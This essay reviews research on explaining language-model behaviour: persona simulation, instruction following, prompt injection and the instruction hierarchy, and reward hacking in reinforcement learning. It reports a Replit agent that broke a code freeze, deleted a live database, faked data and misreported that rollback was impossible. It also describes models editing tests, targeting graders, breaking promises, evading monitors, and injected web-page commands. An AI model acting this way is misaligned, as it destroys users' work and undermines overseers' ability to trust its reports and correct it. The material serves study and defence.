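*Story Imprinting* (2026) casts doubt on that explanation, because stories about people did change the Assistant. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and begins giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterward, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When trained on only the harmless stories, it gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9% of conversations.

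The model also picked up preferences that no character had stated. In some stories, a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narration described hesitant or reluctant body language. A Kimi model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time. After training on stories about helpers who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, it chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time.

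To find out which characters influenced the Assistant most, the researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different quirks. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows, or the reverse. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. When the model was instructed to be dismissive, it adopted the dismissive characters' quirk more often than the helpful characters' quirk.

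This supports the idea that models generalise from one character to similar characters. It fits less well with the idea that training examples are evidence about the Assistant, since a story about a man who changes the subject to bees contains no information about how an AI behaves. *Story Imprinting* proposes that a model's internal state after an insult to a helpful person resembles its state after an insult to the Assistant, so the model continues both in the same way. That is still pattern continuation, but the pattern consists of roles and events instead of words.

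### Could it explain any result?

In a forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning developers who don't know better. If training on such code had made GPT-4o careless but kind, supporters could have said that it had correctly inferred a careless, kind character.

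One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate. He estimated that about a sixth of the answers gave every user of the computer full access to a file when nobody had asked for that. The objector was not persuaded, and said that lazy programmers do this too.

The base rate matters less as flawed answers accumulate. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by a thousand to one, and careless programmers leave a flaw in 20% of their answers while malicious ones do so in 50%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 2.5. After eight flawed answers in a row, the programmer is more likely to be malicious than careless, and the training set had 6,000 flawed answers.

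However, this calculation predicts too large a change. After 6,000 flawed answers, it would put the probability that the Assistant is malicious near 100%, yet GPT-4o gave harmful answers only about a fifth of the time. A competent saboteur would also have good reason to hide his views when asked about ruling the world. I think the formula is useful for predicting which way a model will change, but not by how much.

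In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to use archaic bird names also answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. The objector admitted that if the model had not done this, the result would have been difficult to present as support for the simulator view.

By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some emergent misalignment. Few people would have predicted this result, though once it is known, it is easy to invent a character who fits it, such as a contrarian who likes bad music and says cruel things to annoy people.

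### Mistakes that aren't part of the character

The character a model simulates doesn't explain why the model loses track of a running total, since the Assistant is presumably just as conscientious on turn 15 as on turn 1. A difference in personality also wouldn't explain why GPT-5 could add up far more words in one turn than Claude 4 Sonnet.

Marks and colleagues reply that a model can simulate a character poorly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Similarly, a model that says 9.11 is greater than 9.9 may be simulating a knowledgeable Assistant, but doing it poorly. They give the same explanation for Claude Haiku 4.5, which confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user this was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct.

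That is a reasonable defence, but it limits the view to predicting what an agent will try to do. We need other evidence to know whether the agent will succeed. People could also use the defence to explain away any wrong prediction, unless researchers can show separately that the model lacked the ability. For arithmetic, they can do this by testing the model in several roles. For a lapse of judgment, such as deleting a file without checking for a backup, it is much harder to tell whether the model is simulating a careless character or simulating a careful one poorly.

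### Behaviour that no writer modelled

Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without any human text. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by starting from random weights and playing games. If developers train language models with reinforcement learning for long enough, the models may no longer resemble anyone in the pretraining data. One forum reader suspected that this had already happened with a version of ChatGPT that had learned to hold users' attention in ways probably absent from its training text.

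Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse the characters a model already has, because adapting them is easier than building something new. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms and wings. In their experience, the persona selection model did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. They leave open whether it will remain useful as post-training grows further.

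They also consider whether something other than the Assistant could have goals. They imagine a model that simulates two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. If training rewards the model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. This would deceive the user even though neither character lied, so a test for dishonest characters would not detect it.

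Evidence from current models is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued as if the sentence were part of a programming notebook's metadata. This looks like a base model predicting text, with no sign of hidden goals. But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin flip that would decide its next task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model assigned a probability of 88% to "heads" and 1% to "tails".

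The same pattern appeared across many pairs of tasks, while the base model usually gave heads and tails about equal probability. Sonnet 4.5 was writing the user's words at that point, so the Assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. A pure simulator with a separate character inside it would not do this. The results don't show whether the network has goals of its own or whether training has only made outcomes the Assistant likes seem more probable in general.

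### Predictions made in advance

The forum objector wanted surprising predictions instead of explanations of known results. The persona selection model makes a few predictions, not all of them surprising. Its draft recommended adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training text because models would imitate them. A study by Tice and colleagues, which appeared after the draft was complete, found that adding more descriptions of good AI behaviour to pretraining led to better-behaved assistants, and that adding descriptions of bad behaviour led to worse ones. This was not a completely blind forecast, because Anthropic had already trained on such stories.

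Three months after the model was published, researchers found that character directions form early in pretraining, which is consistent with the model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) likewise found that base models encode the emotional content of text as well as instruction-tuned models do. Earlier interpretability work had suggested the same, so these results were fairly easy to predict.

Developers who want a model to keep its hidden instructions secret could train it to say that it can't reveal them, or to answer falsely. Marks and colleagues make a riskier prediction here, that training the model to answer falsely will make it more willing to lie about other things. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model each way, so that both keep the secret equally well, and comparing how honestly the two copies report on their own work as agents.

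The scenario *AI 2027*, which a commenter quoted in the forum discussion, predicts instead that the helpful, honest character will survive heavy reinforcement learning at first, but that training will gradually change what its traits mean. For example, the model might stop counting a convenient falsehood as dishonest if honesty gets in the way of completing tasks. Eventually it would have drives such as writing working code and gaining knowledge, and would no longer resemble the original character. If that happens, asking what a helpful, honest person would do will predict an agent's behaviour less and less well as reinforcement learning increases.

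## Following instructions when all input is one stream of text

A helpful, honest character would do what its user asked. Calling the model a next-token predictor suggests that it might not, because an instruction is just more text to continue, and the most likely continuation may not be to obey it. An agent built on such a model might not treat its user's instructions as binding, and might fail to distinguish them from other text it reads, such as a command on a web page.

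These predictions are in tension, since an attacker can't do much with a planted command if the system ignores commands. Training models to follow instructions made it important whose instructions they follow.

### What instruction tuning changed

As predicted, base models largely don't treat instructions as binding. Piper reports in The Argument that when she added "answer in iambic pentameter" to her question about the president in 1880, GPT-2 worked the phrase into a story about a Mrs. Taylor.

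In 2022 OpenAI compared GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT, a set of models it made by training GPT-3 further on written demonstrations and people's rankings of answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Both models wrote one token at a time, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, so the later training must account for the preference.

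Piper adds that the training text probably contains few or no history questions answered in iambic pentameter on request. A model that can answer this way has learned something more general than a set of replies. But a preference for one model's answers doesn't show that the model follows every rule every time.

### Many rules at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with one to 12 rules, using a program to check whether they followed each rule. One task asked for a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

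With eight rules, the models followed each rule about 41% of the time on average, but followed all eight in only 5.7% of tasks. GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, following every rule in 64% of tasks overall, though its success rate fell below half at seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so a model's chance of following all of them is roughly the product of its chances of following each. This is LeCun's formula with rules in place of tokens, except that here the independence is measured rather than assumed. The averages are misleading, though. A single model with a 41% chance of following each of eight rules would follow all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The reported average is much higher, at 5.7%, probably because it combines a few strong models with many weak ones.

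Having the models plan before writing made no difference. Letting them correct their answers, or giving them five attempts, allowed them to handle only one or two more rules.

Limited skill explains these failures better than indifference to instructions. The program gave no credit for near misses, such as writing 48 words when the rule asked for 50. Performance fell fastest on rules the model had to track throughout the text, and hardly at all on some simple yes-or-no choices. Most people would also slip if they had to avoid the letter "e" while counting sentences.

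Models can follow much longer lists of rules when the rules are easier. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keywords to include in a text. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply.

Even a small failure rate matters to a business with a long list of policies. If an agent follows each of 50 policies 99% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will follow all of them in only 61% of tasks.

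### Rules that have to last

Users also expect an instruction to stay in force. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models still followed rules taken from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", after 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% with one rule, by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% when the user added the three rules one at a time.

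The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule but 40% when the rules accumulated. The other ten were open models, mostly much weaker than those in today's leading commercial agents.

This decline fits the next-token description better, because self-conditioning on earlier answers that broke the rule could cause it. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, as we would expect if the earlier violations no longer mattered. But the new rule was also more recent, and models may give less weight to instructions far back in the text. Editing the models' earlier answers, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals, would show which explanation is right.

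A model has to find a rule in a long context to follow it, but it may remember the rule and still break it. An agent can therefore quote a rule accurately just after breaking it, as one did in July 2025. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes remembering a rule from following it, and tests whether models still follow rules when a user applies ordinary social pressure.

### The deleted database at Replit

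Replit runs a platform where an AI agent builds software from requests in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an app with it and posted about the experience daily. On the eighth day he complained that the agent was hiding bugs with fake data and reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

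Lemkin had put the project under a code freeze, so the agent was to change nothing. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the order as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SFist (2025) reports that another order told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. They may instead have been about inventing data, because in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin's remark about them follows a description of a database of 4,000 fictional people.

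On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent reported that database queries had returned no results and that it had run commands without permission. Lemkin's team had not realised that the app used the same database for development and live data, so the agent's commands ran on the real records.

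When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had violated his explicit instructions and "panicked instead of thinking". It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and rated the severity at 95 out of 100. It also told him, falsely, that he couldn't recover the data because Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. The rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as reversing database changes.

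Lemkin kept using the agent. On July 20 he posted that there was no way to enforce a code freeze on such platforms, and the agent broke another freeze seconds later. He told Fortune (2025) that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's claim about the database instead of relying on it.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on July 20 that the agent had deleted live data and called the deletion unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV, and said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones.

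Replit (2025) announced on August 1 that the agent could now consult the company's documentation and that a new display made the two databases easier to tell apart. According to a company blog post listed on PulseAugur, Replit also introduced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss changes with the agent without any risk that it will make them. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode doesn't really enforce a freeze.

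According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on the development database and can usually look at live data only through a read-only copy. Replit still applies any changes in the database's structure, including deleted tables and columns, to the live version, but a person now has to publish the app first.

### Would any description have predicted the deletion?

Torsten Volk, an analyst, explained the incident to TechTarget by saying that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'". This explanation fits the false claim about the rollback fairly well. Masad said the agent had no access to the proper internal documents, and a model that lacks an answer will often guess.

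It fits the deletion less well, because the natural continuation of an order to change nothing is to change nothing. To predict the deletion, we would also have to assume something else, for example that the training text contains many sessions in which a programmer finds a test database empty and resets it. That may be true, but it is easy to think of only because we know what happened.

Piper's smart, motivated human would probably not have ignored repeated orders, although human engineers have also deleted live databases by mistake. The agent's confession reads like the apology of a frightened junior developer, which fits the simulator view, but it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent gave the kind that people give. Claude did the same when it explained how it added 36 and 59, and its explanation was incorrect.

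Knowing how Replit had set up its databases would have led to a better forecast than any of these descriptions. Suppose an agent violates a freeze in only one of every 1,000 actions. It has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 actions, and on Replit any violation could reach live data. An engineer who knew this could have predicted, without any theory of language models, that some customer would eventually lose data.

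We can't tell from the incident how often agents break such orders, because nobody counted the freezes that agents obeyed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of the gap between benchmark scores and performance in use. The paper measures rule violations separately from the rest of reliability, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would look good on average.

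### Why a web page can give orders

Lemkin's agent disobeyed its own user. An agent can also go wrong by obeying someone else.

Before each step, the software that runs an agent assembles one long text. It contains the developer's rules (often called the system prompt), the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and whatever its tools have returned, such as emails or web pages. Special tokens mark where each part begins and where it came from. But these markers are tokens too, and the network processes every part with the same weights and has no separate input for commands. A model treats a developer's rule differently from a sentence on a web page only if it learned to do so in training.

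This allows prompt injection, where a third party plants text that the agent reads and obeys. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page might contain an instruction to book a room there immediately. The user never sees the instruction, and the agent may act on it as though the user had written it.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model that takes all its input as one stream of text to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Computer scientists solved that problem by giving programs different privileges. Programmers likewise protect a well-designed database by sending it commands and user input separately, so that it never treats the input as a command. A language model can only learn to tell the two apart, so it may sometimes fail.

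The weakness comes from giving the model rules and web pages as one text, and has little to do with writing one token at a time. A system that produced its whole answer at once would have the same problem if it received its input this way.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual order, in which the developer's system instructions come first, then the user's, then anything in a tool's output.

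Developers can teach a model which instructions to follow by training it on conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict. For example, a tutoring program's system prompt might prohibit giving away answers, while the student insists on having one. Training then raises the probability of replies that follow the system prompt. The training must also include harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse too much.

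OpenAI published results for GPT-5 Mini before and after training of this kind. Its score on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 84% to 95%, and on conflicts between developer and user instructions from 83% to 95%. (OpenAI ranks its own system instructions separately from those of developers who use its models.) On conflicts between system and developer instructions, the score stayed at 86%. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

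Other training may work against the hierarchy. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) found cases where models gave tool output more authority than its rank allows. It suggests this happens because tools are usually right in the examples models learn from. The result of a Python program, for example, is normally better evidence than the user's guess or the model's memory.

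An agent therefore has to trust a tool as a source of facts while refusing to take orders from it. A weather site should be able to change what an agent believes about tomorrow's rain, but not who it sends an email to. People make this distinction so easily that they rarely need to state it. But facts and orders aren't always separate in a text. An installation guide is mostly instructions, and an agent installing the software should follow most of them.

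### How far the success rate has fallen

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI system it trained to find successful attacks. In results from August 2026, direct attempts by a user to override higher-ranking instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Instructions planted in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time. One type of attack worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, but less than 10% of the time against Sol.

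A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks through outside content, up from 96.23%. The attacks' success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. In tests where instructions directly conflicted, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks.

Anthropic's models have also improved. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's June system card, which gives a success rate of 0.41% for planted instructions in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers in that test could adapt their attempts to the model's responses. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate at the time on an external benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in testing AI systems against attacks.

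We can't compare OpenAI's percentages with Anthropic's, because the tests use different tasks and attacks. OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so they may do worse against different kinds of attack. Outside the standard tests, GPT-Red got an agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an item worth over $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

A low success rate per attempt also offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since some will never work on a given task however often the attacker repeats them. Even so, a rate that sounds negligible can be too high for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages.

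### Limiting what an obedient agent can do

An agent's permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. TechRepublic recommends having ordinary software check every action against what the user is allowed to do, and requiring a person to approve payments, data exports and deletions. An agent that can read email but can't send it can't forward a confidential message, even if an attacker plants an instruction to do so. Replit's read-only copy likewise protects live data, both from an agent that misreads its instructions and from one that obeys the wrong person.

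These measures also make the agent less useful, because people often want it to send the email or make the payment. If the agent asks for approval too often, users may start approving without reading. Better training can partly substitute for these measures, because it lets developers grant more permissions at the same level of risk.

If we know that an agent receives all its input as one stream of text, we can therefore predict fairly well what kind of weakness it will have, but not how often it will fail. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both receive their rules and web pages as one sequence of tokens, yet the attacks succeeded 18 times as often against Sol. Someone who knew only that both were next-token predictors could have predicted that planted instructions would sometimes work on them, but not the success rate for either model.

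People also obey planted instructions, so Piper's description of the model as a smart human doesn't rule out this kind of failure. An accountant may pay a forged invoice because an email seems to come from the chief executive. But the accountant has usually been deceived about who is asking. An agent can transfer money merely because a web page it was reading told it to, which few people would do.

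The accountant can also phone the chief executive, and may become suspicious after a few strange emails. An agent that starts each task with a fresh context has no memory of earlier attempts to trick it, unless the software around it keeps a record. A text that tricks one agent may also work on every other agent that runs the same model, whereas a second accountant may spot a forged invoice that the first one missed.

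## Agents trained by reward, and why they cheat

An agent can also work against its user without any attacker, if its training rewarded something slightly different from what the user wants. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants a working program, but the scoring program used in training may have checked only whether the code passed a set of tests. An agent that rewrote the tests would then have earned the same score as one that fixed the bug.

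This suggests that we could instead describe a modern agent as a system that does whatever earned high scores in training. Like "next-token predictor", this description fits part of how developers make these systems, but it leads to different predictions about how they will fail.

### Scoring an attempt instead of a token

*The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides training into five parts. The model receives a task, such as repairing a function, and a harness gives it tools. The model then makes an attempt, called a rollout, while the software records every step. A reward function scores the attempt, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high scores more likely.

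Many different programs would repair the function, so no single next token is the correct one. Pretraining lowers the loss

L(q) = − average over training texts of (1/n) × Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

while reinforcement learning raises the expected score

J(q) = average over the model's own attempts of R(attempt)

Here q is the probability the model gives to a token, and R might be 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. People wrote the texts in the first formula, but the model produces the attempts in the second, so the material it learns from there changes as the model changes.

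The usual algorithm in mid-2026 was GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores:

A = (R − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The trainer raises the probability of every token the model wrote in an attempt if the attempt's A is positive, and lowers it if A is negative. If one of eight attempts passes, its A is about 2.6 and each of the others has an A of about −0.4. If all eight fail, A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from the task.

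All the tokens in an attempt share one score, so if an agent repairs a function but falsely reports that it also checked the documentation, training makes both the repair and the false report more likely. If the model can't do a task honestly and one of the eight attempts succeeds by cheating, training reinforces only that attempt.

### How a rare cheat becomes common

Suppose that an agent makes an honest attempt at a repair 98% of the time, edits the tests 1% of the time, and reports that it can't do the job 1% of the time. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, edited tests always pass, and a report of failure never does. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the trainer discards every attempt that fails and trains the model to reproduce the rest. If it reproduces them exactly, then after each round

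new share = old share × (pass rate of the strategy / average pass rate)

| Rounds of training | Honest attempts | Edited tests | Reports of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| 6 | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The trainer in this example uses the ordinary next-token loss. Only the training text has changed, from what people wrote to what passed the tests, and that change alone raises the frequency of the habit from 1% to 93%.

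How fast cheating spreads depends on how hard it is to pass the tests honestly. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, editing the tests would take 44 rounds to become the more common strategy. If they never passed, it would take one round, as long as the sampled attempts included at least one cheat. In real training, the model also gets better at honest repairs, which slows the spread.

If we describe an agent as trained by reward rather than as a next-token predictor, we should expect its failures to follow flaws in the scoring, whatever the statistics of human text. It should cheat most often where honest work rarely succeeds, and its cheating should change with what it has learned about how its work will be scored. This assumes that the model found a flaw during training and that its current task is similar enough for the habit of exploiting it to carry over.

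### Cheating in coding agents

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, deliberately produced this kind of cheating. It trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks and scored them only on whether their solutions passed unit tests. Both learned to modify the test files. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four games with different loopholes, including one where they could tamper with the reward and one where they evaluated their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

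Commercial models also cheat. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 describe reward hacking. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

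*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports on two unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in its training. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the models aimed their final actions at the grader, the program that scores their work, in 39–42% of runs. They searched for or read the grader in up to a third of runs. These rates would probably be much lower on ordinary jobs, where an agent seldom comes across a grading script.

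Tasks that nobody can complete honestly are a cleaner test, because any apparent success must involve cheating. Vaid's faulty test was one such task, and adding one sentence about how submissions would be marked made GPT-5.6 Luna cheat far more often. We would expect that change from a model trained by reward, since the sentence contained no example of cheating to imitate. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on the same test, so reinforcement learning doesn't make cheating inevitable, and what the developer rewards matters.

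Developers can add a monitor that penalises cheating, but Hu and colleagues warn that this may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of obvious cheats and 10% of subtle ones, and the trainer discards everything the monitor catches. The ratio of subtle to obvious cheats then grows ninefold each round. Even if obvious cheats are a thousand times more common at first, subtle ones outnumber them after four rounds.

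Hu and colleagues instead let the model learn from detected cheats, but confine that learning to a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. In small models, this prevented cheating, including some the monitor had not detected, and the models still learned the intended task.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Good behaviour can also come from pursuing reward. A model that tries to get a high score from its grader will act the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished these motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

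Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because models may recognise a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. In one set, OpenAI's grader gave higher marks to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

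grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If a model uses comprehensions 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. Users must have the opposite preference to the grader because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted it too. The documents never described an AI acting on anyone's preference, so the models had no example to imitate.

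The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3 from one training run, which aimed at capability and had no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version and gave them 14 coding tests. On average, later versions favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

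Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
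|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that further training had improved it. In one run where it believed the opposite, it recalled the leadership's rule, reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word, and decided to make the promise and break it. The two versions differed similarly in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a report.

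These results are hard to derive from next-token prediction alone, which gives no reason to expect a model to increasingly favour a grader over its users. The researchers implanted the beliefs by ordinary next-token training on documents, but how the models used them depended on how much reinforcement learning they had already had. The blog version, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simple example from outside the main experiment. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt showed a grader rewarding even ones, and a version of the model from late in training answered 4.

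To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to Redwood's two cheating models. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the versions tested were not the product OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results may be right, since Olmo's training was probably much lighter than o3's. The documents may also have failed to change Olmo's beliefs enough, which Højmark and colleagues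 warn can happen when applying the method to a new model.

The experiment can't show why a model sides with its grader. The model may seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several related motives that training would favour about equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. For most agents in use today, the motive makes little difference to the next task, but it would matter if an agent believed that nobody was grading its work any longer.

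### Why traits spread during training

Reward can also change traits that no grader checks. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in how common a trait is = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 otherwise, w is the factor by which training multiplies the attempt's probability before rescaling, and Cov is their covariance. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in attempts that score well, even if it did nothing to earn the score. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched the changes they observed in language models trained with GRPO.

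This could explain some overstated reports. Suppose that half of an agent's attempts pass, and that it ends 70% of the passing attempts and 50% of the failing ones with a confident claim of success. Overall, 60% of its attempts end with such a claim. If the trainer keeps only the passing attempts, the share rises to 70% in the text the model learns from, even though no grader read the claims. A model that has learned to end its work confidently may also do so after it fails. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones in a training run.

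*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, studies which training pressures make a trait more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, and they checked it against several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

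A small hypothetical calculation shows why variety could have this effect. In each training environment, a model can use either a trick that works only there or a general strategy of working out what the grader checks. The general strategy starts out 10,000 times rarer than each trick. Every update doubles the odds of whatever works in the current environment, and there are 20 updates in total.

With one environment, both strategies double 20 times, so the general strategy is still 10,000 times rarer than the trick. With two environments, the general strategy doubles 20 times and each trick doubles ten times, so the general strategy is about ten times rarer than each trick. With four environments, each trick doubles five times, and the general strategy becomes about three times as common as each trick.

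*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. In that model, reward-seeking dominates by the end of training if the training is varied enough, however unlikely it was at the start.

These models are based on the assumption that learning the general strategy in one environment strengthens it in all the others. Under them, varied training isn't necessarily bad, because reading the request carefully and following it is also a general strategy. Where the scoring is sound, following the request and focusing on the grader earn the same reward, so variety favours neither. Focusing on the grader has an advantage only in environments where the behaviour that scores best differs from what was requested. A developer who adds many new environments without checking their scoring may therefore get a more capable agent that is also better at finding flaws in the scoring.

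### Does reward add abilities or select among them?

Defenders of the next-token description can reply that reward only changes how often a model uses behaviours it learned in pretraining. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward function evaluates only what the model tries. In the example of the edited tests, the cheat spread only because the model already used it 1% of the time.

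Some training methods make this explicit by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. If q₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing an attempt y, the best possible model under the penalty has

q*(y) ∝ q₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a score of 1 multiplies an attempt's odds by about 22,000 relative to a score of 0. If the only successful strategy starts at one in 22,000, it ends up at about 50%, while one that starts at one in a billion stays below one in 40,000.

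Real training may disadvantage rare strategies even more, because the model has to happen to try one before it can learn from it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting point strongly affects what training reinforces.

Some experiments support the selection view. *What is Reinforcement Learning?* reports that training on a single example raised a model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. One problem can't teach the algebra and geometry needed for hundreds of others, so the model must have had most of that knowledge already. Part of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the form the marking program required.

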